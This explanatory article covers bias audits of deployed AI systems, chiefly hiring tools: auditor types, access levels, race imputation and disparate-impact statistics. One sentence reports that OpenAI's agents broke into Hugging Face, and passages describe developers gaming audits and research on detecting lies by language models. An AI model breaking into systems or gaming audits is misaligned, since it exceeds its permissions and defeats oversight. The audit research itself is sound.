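# Bias audits of deployed AI systems and the role of stakeholder consultation

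## What is a bias audit of an AI system, and who carries it out?

A bias audit checks whether an AI system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people, using criteria set in advance. Audits cover systems that rank job applicants, score borrowers, choose who sees an advertisement or flag welfare claims, and they now also cover language models. Most of the public evidence concerns hiring because New York City has required published audits of hiring tools since 2023.

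In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company that sells personnel software, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). The software allegedly kept him from getting more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's latest court filings, which describe the three features in dispute: Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch brings up past applicants for recruiters. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. A hearing on 9 March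 2027 will address whether other applicants may sue as a group.

Workday is the developer of Spotlight because it builds the system, and the vendor because it sells the system to others. An employer that uses the software to sort its applicants is a deployer. One firm can be both developer and deployer, as Workday is when it uses Spotlight on its own job applicants. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports on an analysis of those applicants that Secretariat, an outside firm, made at Workday's request.

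The law forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a trait, for example by rejecting every applicant over 50. Disparate impact, which specialists in employment testing call adverse impact, means that a practice neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group. Workday has responded to the suit by saying that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If true, this would rebut the plainest kind of disparate treatment claim, but the software could still have a disparate impact, because ordinary facts about a career can stand in for a protected trait. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let a claim go forward that the software can weed out disabled people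 through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history.

Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that deleting the protected trait from the data does not remove a model's bias, because proxies for the trait remain. Ferrara also describes the reverse problem, in which a model may mark a group down on one feature and up on another, so that the group totals are equal even though individuals faced different rules. An auditor who compares only totals will miss this unequal treatment.

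### What makes an examination an audit

In the same public statement, Workday said it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Such a test becomes an audit when someone measures the system against criteria fixed in advance, gathers evidence and reports a finding. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) bases its definition of an audit on these criteria, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an effective external audit must end in an outcome, such as pass or fail, that others can act on.

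In one published hiring audit, the auditing firm BABL AI examined Eightfold software that scores how well applicants match a job. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) sets out the criteria, refers to the evidence received and concludes, in the phrasing of financial auditors, that the work conforms "in all material respects". That opinion covers the "bias testing and results" that Eightfold presented to BABL AI, so the numbers came from the company being audited.

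Outside such documents, people use the word "audit" loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, including simple measurements of accuracy. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of whole AI systems, uses a stricter definition that requires an independent auditor, adherence to an established standard or certification, and an examination of the whole system. Most of the audits reviewed had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. The review concludes that they are closer to evaluations. However, over 66% of them were concepts or proposals, so the figures describe the research literature more than the commercial audits that employers buy.

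Three neighbouring activities often go by the same name:

- An **impact assessment** is a forecast, which an organisation usually makes about its own plans. EU data protection law, for instance, requires one before high-risk processing of personal data, with a description of the processing, the risks to people and the measures against them. Canada's version for federal agencies was, when Cen and Alur described it, a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. Nobody has to show how the system in fact treated anyone.
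- **Ordinary model testing** tells a developer how well the system performs, often as one overall figure. It needs no outside yardstick and no published result, and an overall figure can hide a group for whom the system works badly.
- **Certification** ends in a mark or certificate on which buyers and authorities can rely. The EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, uses this model for high-risk systems. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe the procedure: a conformity assessment, which in certain cases falls to an outside "notified body", then a signed declaration and a CE label. An audit can supply evidence for a certificate without being one.

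*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) points out that the International Organization for Standardization uses "audit" for management processes and "evaluation" for products. By that definition, most bias audits of hiring tools would be evaluations.

### Three kinds of auditor

The developer's or deployer's own staff carry out an internal audit. They usually have the most access to the source code, training data, the model and its quality checks, and they can change the product while there is still time. However, Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results with outsiders, and that outsiders do not regard them as credible.

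In a commissioned audit, the company being audited chooses and pays an outside firm or team of researchers to do the work. The auditors' access depends on their contract, which, according to Cen and Alur, typically sets the scope of the audit and the level of engagement. New York City's law calls such a firm an "independent auditor", and BABL AI describes itself that way in the Eightfold audit, adding that its fee "is unrelated to the decision rendered". Deployers, as well as vendors, commission audits. PwC (2026), the accounting and consulting group, engaged an outside entity to audit a tool used in its own hiring. The audit was completed on 21 May 2026, and PwC published the results while reserving the right to argue that the tool falls outside the city's law.

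An independent audit comes from a regulator, court monitor, journalist or researcher whom the company does not control and cannot veto. Access varies most in this group. A regulator may have legal power to demand records, while journalists and academics mostly have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and record outputs, as any user can. *AI auditing* (2024) reports that auditors with no tie to the company struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation, and that they risk retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish. Even litigation, which can force a company to hand over documents, leaves gaps in the evidence. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. More than 15,000 people have joined the case on the ground of age.

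The literature labels auditors inconsistently, so who chose the auditor and who paid are better guides than the label. Cen and Alur call a hired outside firm an "external" auditor, while *AI auditing* calls the same firm "internal" because it has a contract with the organization it audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call a paid consultant's work a "third party" audit, but that the payment may disqualify it as "external" oversight.

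Researchers disagree about which examinations count as audits. *Outsider Oversight* reports that investigations by journalists, academics and non-profit organisations, however important, do not conventionally count, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits* likewise reserves the word for examinations with formal access to the system. The 2026 review of system audits instead requires that the auditor have no stake in the result. Very few examinations meet both requirements, because auditors usually get formal access by signing a contract with the company, which gives them a stake. Regulators are the main exception. It seems more useful to call all three kinds of examination audits and to ask, for each one, what the auditor could see and who could have stopped the report.

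### Auditing a system in use

Before release, a developer chooses the test data and settings, so it can try cases that have not yet arisen and catch faults before they hurt anyone. But the people in the test set are not the people who will apply to a particular employer, and a score affects applicants only once someone decides how to use it.

The same software and applicants can produce different audit results depending on the cut-off score an employer uses. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above 60 on a test, while 10 of the men and 4 of the women score above 90. An employer who interviews everyone above 60 advances women at 90% of the men's rate, while an employer who interviews only those above 90 advances women at 40% of the men's rate. An auditor of the product therefore has to pick a cut-off. BABL AI's *Harver Platform 2025 Bias Audit* (2025), which covers an assessment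 platform for employers, counted candidates as recommended if they scored at or above the 46th percentile. The resulting rates apply to employers who use that cut-off.

Vendors and auditors have disagreed about which settings an audit should test. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have used the 99% confidence threshold that the company recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used 80% because that was the default. Vecchione and colleagues favor auditing systems under actual rather than ideal conditions of use, which is surely right for a deployed system, because customers don't have to follow the vendor's recommendations.

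Configuration varies, as thresholds do. Workday says that each customer enables and configures its own features, and that two different companies built the three features on different training data. It also says that, of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not. An audit of Workday's software in general would therefore reveal little about how any one of those employers used it.

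The people who act on an AI system's output can also remove a bias or add one. HackerRank, which sells coding tests, says that its plagiarism detector never drops a candidate automatically and that the customer's staff read a report and decide. Vecchione and colleagues cite research on criminal courts in which judges followed risk scores inconsistently, which may have skewed outcomes further by race and age. They also cite a review of more than 100 field studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of the studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, but the reviewers found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. An audit that examines only the system's scores cannot detect these effects. Workday argues that because recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, a court could judge the company's role only job by job.

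### Where the method comes from

Bias audits of AI systems descend from earlier field tests for discrimination. In the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups and researchers surveyed how often people met with discrimination, and residents often collected the data themselves. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, and information was the groups' main means of persuasion. By the 1970s the federal housing department was sponsoring large studies, again with community groups, in which people went looking for homes. These studies documented widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers. The core of the method is the paired test, described in *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), in which two testers who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers compare their treatment over many such visits.

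Researchers later replaced human testers with fictitious résumés. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending four résumés to each employer, and those that signalled a Black applicant drew markedly fewer callbacks. Using résumés allowed larger studies and more statistical control, but Vecchione and colleagues argue that it also cut researchers off from the communities that had once helped design and run the studies. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the approach to algorithms, with real or simulated users in place of testers. Employment law added a numerical benchmark, the four-fifths rule, which the hiring-software firm HiredScore traces to the federal Uniform Guidelines, issued in 1978.

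*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made algorithm audits famous, tested three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared the services' errors across combinations of sex and skin type.

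| Error rate (%) | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

To check whether the pattern arose because the European portraits were better photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where image quality was even and skin types varied. The pattern held, and every error Microsoft's service made there was on a darker-skinned woman. The study was an independent audit with black-box access. It tested products on sale, using posed portraits, and could not show how any customer was using those products.

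*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), the sequel to that audit, is the best early evidence that publishing such results changes products. It repeated the test and found that all three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, with error rates for darker-skinned women down by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named did far worse on the same faces, with Amazon's service misclassifying 31.37% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%. This comparison suggests that publication led to the improvements but doesn't establish it, because nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's service the year before.

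Amazon's later results support the same reading. *Saving Face* (2020) reports a test on a different set of faces, done after Amazon had also been publicly audited and had updated its product. The gap in gender classification between the best-served and worst-served groups was now 0.50 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, compared with 19.10 for Clarifai, another vendor. But large disparities remained on other tasks, even at the companies that had improved, which suggests that they had fixed little beyond what the auditors had publicly tested.

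## What are the steps of an audit, and what must the auditor be given?

The face recognition audits suggest that companies mostly repair what auditors have publicly tested. If so, much of an audit's effect depends on choices the auditor makes before testing. An invented example shows where those choices arise. A supermarket chain uses a vendor's tool to screen applications for store jobs. The tool sorts each application into a job category, gives it a score between 0 and 1, and recommends an interview if the score passes a cut-off. The chain hires an outside auditor to find out whether the tool disadvantages women or applicants of any race.

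### One audit from start to finish

The auditor starts by writing down what the audit covers: version 4.2 of the tool, the recommendation to interview, and everyone who applied for a store job between January and June. The vendor may replace version 4.2 next month with a model that behaves differently, and a tool that treats cashier applicants evenly may not do the same for supervisor applicants. The auditor must also decide whether to examine only the recommendations or also the managers' decisions. New York City's rules leave that choice open, according to Cen and Alur.

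The next step is to list possible harms. For example, the tool might mark down people who took time out to raise children, or fail to recognise foreign qualifications. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recommends failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique in which a team lists the foreseeable ways a product can fail and ranks them by likelihood and severity, so that testing starts with the worst. Past applicants can add harms that neither the vendor nor the auditor would think of.

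The auditor then chooses the groups to compare, including combinations such as Black women, and states how large a gap would count as a finding. That threshold is hard to set. Safety engineering usually defines a tolerable level of risk, but Raji and colleagues knew of no equivalent for ethical harms, and they expect engineers to ask how close to equality is close enough. The auditor should still settle on a figure before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that the tool passes.

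The auditor asks for access and data only at this point: six months of applications, scores and interview decisions, applicants' self-reported race and sex, the vendor's documentation, and an account for submitting test applications. Testing can then begin. Suppose the auditor finds that the tool recommends 40% of the men who apply to be shift supervisors and 30% of the women.

The vendor can't tell from those two percentages what to repair. The fault could be in the sorting, the scoring or the cut-off, so the auditor follows the applications through each stage. The auditor finds that the tool files experience of running a loading bay under "supervision" but experience of running a bakery counter under "customer service", and more of the women come from bakery counters. The fault is therefore in the sorting, and the scoring and cut-off only pass it on.

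The auditor, the vendor and the chain agree that the vendor will retrain the sorting stage by a set date, and that store managers will read all supervisor applications themselves until then. It is better for the vendor to design the repair, because an auditor who did so would later have to judge their own work. The auditor reports, then tests again when version 4.3 arrives, because a repair can fail or move the problem to another group. Further tests should follow even if the vendor changes nothing, because audit evidence also goes out of date when the incoming data or the conditions of use change, as Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*.

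### How published frameworks divide the work

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed their framework for internal audits done before a product launches. It has five stages, each of which produces a set of documents. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools that auditors use or could use, interviewed 35 practitioners, and derived seven audit stages from what the tools do.

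| Step in the supermarket audit | Raji and colleagues | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fix version, decision and population | Scoping | Harms discovery |
| List harms | Scoping and mapping | Harms discovery |
| Choose groups and criteria | Scoping | Standards identification and management |
| Obtain access and data | Mapping and artifact collection | Transparency infrastructure; data collection |
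| Test | Testing | Performance analysis |
| Look for causes | Mapping, testing and reflection | Performance analysis |
| Agree remedies | Reflection | Advocacy |
| Report | Reflection | Audit communication |
| Retest | No separate stage | No separate stage |

The differences depend mostly on whether the auditor works inside or outside the company. An internal auditor knows that the product exists and can interview the engineers. Raji and colleagues give the example of an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The documentation of the training data shows that more than three quarters of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors can identify a likely weakness before they run any tests. In their other example, a tool for screening reports of child abuse, the company may cancel the project as a result of the audit. An auditor who arrives after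 launch can also recommend withdrawal, but by then the tool has already affected people. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and they treat internal audits as one check among several.

Outside auditors may first have to discover that an organisation uses an AI system, so Ojewale and colleagues count this as part of harms discovery. They also distinguish two ways of getting evidence. Transparency infrastructure is access that the company provides, such as an interface for queries. Data collection is gathering evidence without the company's help, for example by scraping a website or asking users to donate their data.

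Audit tools are concentrated in the middle of the process. More than 180 help with standards and more than 110 with measuring performance, but only two help auditors communicate their results. Kun observes that the seven stages include no explicit step for updating the system. Auditors therefore have very little software to help them get a measured disparity fixed.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, widen the examination to how an organisation built and runs its system. Outside assessors interview everyone from managers to affected communities and grade each stage of the work against a rubric. The researchers tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, with encouraging early results. They call it "assurance" because they use "audit" to mean an examination of outcomes after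 release. By that definition, the supermarket's auditor goes beyond an audit when they start looking for causes.

### What each level of access can establish

Cen and Alur regard black-box access, which shows the auditor only the system's outputs, as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Seeing the training data or the design cannot replace testing the finished model, because developers can train many models from the same data and design, and those models may differ in fairness. Black-box tests also keep the vendor's code secret and can be reused if the vendor changes the model's architecture. But they would not have revealed the sorting mistake to the supermarket's auditor, who would have seen only the final recommendation.

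Logs show how real applicants fared, which invented test applications cannot. Documentation can show what the developer trained the system to do and which faults the developer already knew about. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this background information "outside-the-box" access and say that it lets auditors trace a problem to a dataset or a design decision. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed algorithm, which around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that weight. Documentation can also show what developers intended, which matters in much of US law and is not evident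 from the trained model alone.

White-box access means access to the model itself, including its parameters and intermediate calculations. Auditors can then search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, study its components separately and retrain it to see what it has learned. Casper and colleagues describe a test of whether a language model adapts its answers to the user's politics. If nobody can work out the user's politics from the model's internal state, that is stronger evidence against such adaptation than any number of sample conversations. An auditor of a hiring tool could look for traces of an applicant's sex in the same way. Grey-box access gives the auditor part of this information, such as the probabilities behind an output.

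Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit requires access to more than a system's outputs. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs for the test cases. Companies object that deeper access exposes trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose protecting these secrets by running the auditor's analyses on the developer's servers, having auditors work in a secure room on the premises, and adopting confidentiality rules from financial auditing.

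In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the dispute experimentally. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with a known gap between two groups' average predictions, and built a small neural network to act as the auditor and estimate the gaps. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, the size of the auditor's network, and how much of each classifier the auditor could see. With a reasonably large network, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger network cut it by 2 to 10 points, and seeing inside the classifiers cut it by only 1 to 3. The small benefit of seeing inside makes sense, because the gap is a difference between average outputs and can be estimated from the outputs alone.

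The result reversed in a second experiment, in which the developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the classifier's response to a different, similar input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no outputs could do no better than guess which answers were false, however many queries it made. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, seeing the raw score behind each decision added 0.08 on average, and access to two of the three internal layers added another 0.06 and 0.05. In a third experiment, on lies told by large language models, access to the layer nearest the output added 0.13, while deeper layers added almost nothing. However, the detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data.

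Outputs are enough to measure a gap if the auditor can make many queries and trusts the answers. A commissioned auditor who receives results from the vendor largely has to assume they are accurate. The fairness experiment was also artificial. The classifiers had five input features, and the simulated auditor had practised on more than 1,000 models for which it was given the true gaps. Each query also stated the imaginary person's group, which real applications often don't.

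### How the auditor learns applicants' race or sex

The simplest way to learn applicants' race is to ask them. Self-reported race is the usual benchmark for other methods, but some applicants decline to answer and others answer late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) compared measured health disparities before and after late reports of patients' race came in. It found that the earlier measurements had errors whose size and direction depended on the groups compared and the health condition. Imputing the missing data did not solve the problem.

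Auditors can also get demographic data by linking records. North Carolina's voter register, for instance, contains voters' names and self-reported race, so an auditor could match applicants to it by name. This works only for people who appear in both files, and the auditor can confuse two people with the same name.

When neither source is available, auditors in the United States often impute race from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), set out how it used the method to check lenders for discrimination. The calculation starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then updates that share using the address:

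$$p_k = \frac{n_k\,a_k}{n_1 a_1 + n_2 a_2 + \dots + n_K a_K}$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that the person belongs to racial group *k*, out of *K* groups. The name term, *n<sub>k</sub>*, is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The address term, *a<sub>k</sub>*, is the share of the group's national population that lives in the person's neighbourhood. The denominator adds up the same product for every group, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

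Take an applicant named Smith. In the census list that the CFPB used, 73% of Smiths reported being non-Hispanic White, so the surname alone gives a probability of 0.73. Now suppose that Smith's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 of the country's White adults and 8 in every 100,000 of all other adults. Treating everyone else as a single group, the probability that this Smith is White becomes:

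$$\frac{0.73 \times 1}{0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times 8} = \frac{0.73}{2.89} \approx 0.25$$

Adding the address changes the applicant's more likely group from White to non-White. If the auditor labels each person with the more likely group, every Smith in this neighbourhood counts as non-White, although about a quarter of them are White. The CFPB also had to leave out people whose names were not on the list, which covers about 90% of the population. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within a racial group, which is false when relatives live near each other.

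### How imputation distorts the measured gap

Random labelling errors make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the two groups are the same size, and imputation mislabels a fifth of each group as the other. The tool then appears to recommend 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46% of White applicants and 34% of Black applicants, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

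Real errors are rarely random, and they can widen the measured gap instead of narrowing it. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of the method that also uses first names. They took about 1.85 million North Carolina voters with self-reported race and assigned each the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. The imputation labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, almost a third, as White. Based on self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Mixing the groups through mislabelling would by itself have reduced that gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with imputed race was $3.42.

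The likely reason is that both the imputation and the premiums depended on ZIP code, so the imputation errors were correlated with the prices. Adjusting for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment narrowed the gaps to $1.74 by self-report and $2.27 by imputation, but the two methods still disagreed. A hiring tool that uses an applicant's address could produce the same kind of distortion.

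Auditors can avoid hard labels by counting Smith as 25% White and 75% non-White. But this weighting understates a gap whenever errors in the predicted race are correlated with the outcome, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). If the auditor labels only people above some probability, the measured gap may be too large or too small depending on the threshold, a problem *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) analyses. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business lending in which these errors biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

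Imputing race from surnames is also harder for women, because when a woman takes her husband's surname, it is evidence of his race instead of hers. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) expresses the resulting bias as the product of three quantities: the share of a group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race, how much less likely the imputation is to place these women in their own group, and how much their outcomes differ from those of the group's other women. If any of these is zero, this source of bias disappears. An audit that reports separately on, say, Hispanic women should check all three.

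*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that surname, address and similar clues generally cannot determine the true gap between groups, however many people the data cover. They can only narrow it to a range consistent with the data. An auditor whose only data on race are imputed should publish that range, or at least compare the imputed data with self-reports from some of the same applicants.

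### The conflict with privacy law

Auditors need data on the traits that privacy rules discourage organisations from recording. According to Xin and colleagues, US credit law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race, although a separate statute requires it for mortgages. The ban makes it harder for lenders to use race in their decisions, but it also means that auditors of car loans or credit cards have to guess applicants' race. Cen and Alur note that in the European Union even regulators may handle personal data only in ways that are necessary and proportionate, so a request for every applicant's ethnicity needs a good justification.

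Imputation spares people from answering a question about race, but it attaches a guess, which may be wrong, to a named person who never agreed to it. New York City's 2023 rules for hiring audits exclude imputed and inferred data, so applicants who skip the race question drop out of the racial comparison, which can change the result. In the supermarket's case, a reasonable compromise would be for the auditor to keep the applicants' answers separate from the hiring files, give the chain only group totals, and delete the individual records afterwards. Software can also help. Ojewale and colleagues list Airbnb's Project Lighthouse among the tools designed to ease privacy concerns when companies share data.

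### What a usable report contains

A good report lets an outsider work out what the auditor tested and how much weight the result can bear. For the supermarket, it would include:

- the tool's name and version number, the features switched on, the cut-off, and the dates of the data and the tests;
- the decision and population covered, the number of applicants in each group, and how many people the auditor left out and why;
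- the criteria and when the auditor fixed them, the source of the data on race and sex, and the likely error if any of it was imputed;
- what the auditor could see, what the company refused to provide, who supplied the data, who paid, and who could edit the text;
- the results for every group tested, including the unremarkable ones;
- the likely causes, the agreed remedies, who is responsible for them, and the date of the next test.

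Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot properly interpret a result without knowing the auditor's access and methods. This applies well beyond hiring. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. Readers who know those terms will not assume that a problem was absent because the report didn't mention it.

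New York City's rules require an auditor who uses test data in place of records of real applicants to explain why and say how they obtained the data. Practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues that companies often omit or only partly disclose how they sampled their data, where it came from and which version of the model produced it.

The limitations should be specific enough to change how someone uses the result. It would help the supermarket chain to read that the audit covered only store jobs, that 22% of applicants did not state their race, and that the auditor could not test for bias against disabled applicants because nobody had recorded disability. A general warning that "results may not generalise" would give the chain no useful information. The report should also include the version number, so that an applicant whom the tool rejected in September can tell whether the audit examined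 the software that rejected them.

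## How does an auditor test for disparate impact?

The supermarket's auditor found that the tool recommended 40% of the men who applied to be shift supervisors and 30% of the women. Whether this gap is evidence of disparate impact also depends on how many people applied and which of them the auditor counted.

### Selection rate, scoring rate and impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool advances:

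$$s_g = \frac{\text{applicants from group } g \text{ who advance}}{\text{all applicants from group } g}$$

Some tools only give a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, New York City's *§ 5-300 Definitions* provides the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone scored. Either rate can go into the impact ratio, which divides a group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

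$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

Suppose 400 White and 100 Black applicants apply for a job, and the tool advances 240 White and 45 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. At the White rate, 15 more Black applicants would have advanced.

The ratio covers only people who applied, so an employer whose advertisements never reach Black jobseekers could still have a ratio of 1. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) therefore also compares clients' hires with the population recorded in the US census.

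### The four-fifths rule

Most people compare an impact ratio with 0.8, the benchmark from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, which are federal regulations (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Under this rule, the 0.75 in the example is a sign of adverse impact.

The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive has made the group's applicants atypical. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

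A ratio of 0.8 has never been the legal limit, as *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) explains, although many developers treat it as one. The Supreme Court noted in 1988 that the four-fifths rule had given courts no more than a rule of thumb, and federal appeals courts have declined to make it the test for disparate impact. Employers have lost cases with ratios above 0.8 and won cases with ratios below it. Even a convincing disparity doesn't settle a case, because the employer can then try to show that the practice is job-related and necessary. The federal guidelines that contain the rule may also be rescinded. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law, and a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House, according to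 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The four-fifths rule can also fail an employer with a small gap in hiring rates and pass one with a much larger gap. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, although its gap is half a percentage point, while the second passes with 0.81 despite a gap of 17 points. The second employer rejects 10% of White applicants and 27% of Black applicants, so a Black applicant is 2.7 times as likely to be rejected. When a tool lets most people through, the auditor should report rejection rates too.

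### Could the gap be due to chance?

A tool that treats two groups alike will rarely advance exactly the same share of each, because different people apply each month. The two-proportion z-test compares the observed gap with the gap that this variation would typically produce:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the two selection rates, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate of both groups taken together. In the example *p̂* is 285/500, or 0.57, which gives:

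$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.45}{\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.43 \times \left(\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}} = \frac{0.15}{0.055} \approx 2.7$$

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction, because chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time. The table shows the example alongside two others. The interval in the fourth column is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

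| Higher group | Lower group | Impact ratio | 95% interval | z | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 of 400 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.94 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| 24 of 40 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.75 | 0.43 to 1.30 | 1.1 | 27% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,700 of 10,000 (47%) | 0.94 | 0.91 to 0.97 | 4.2 | 0.002% |

The first row gives good evidence that the rates differ, but weaker evidence that the true ratio is below 0.8, since the interval runs up to 0.94. The z-test checks only whether the two rates are equal, not whether they satisfy the four-fifths rule.

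The second row has the same ratio but far fewer people. Its interval includes both severe bias against the lower group and an advantage for it, so the audit has established almost nothing and needs more data. A vendor might report this as "no significant difference", which a hurried reader might mistake for a finding of no bias.

The gap in the third row is almost certainly real and fairly small, but 300 more people would still have advanced at the higher group's rate. Raghavan and Kim point out that a test with enough data will detect small, idiosyncratic differences that may not warrant legal action. Whether 3 percentage points matter depends on the job and on whether the vendor could easily remove the gap.

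Some researchers, including Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is significant. This test would flag only the first row. It is a sensible filter for an investigator with hundreds of jobs to examine, but for a single audit, the rates, counts and interval are more informative than a pass or fail.

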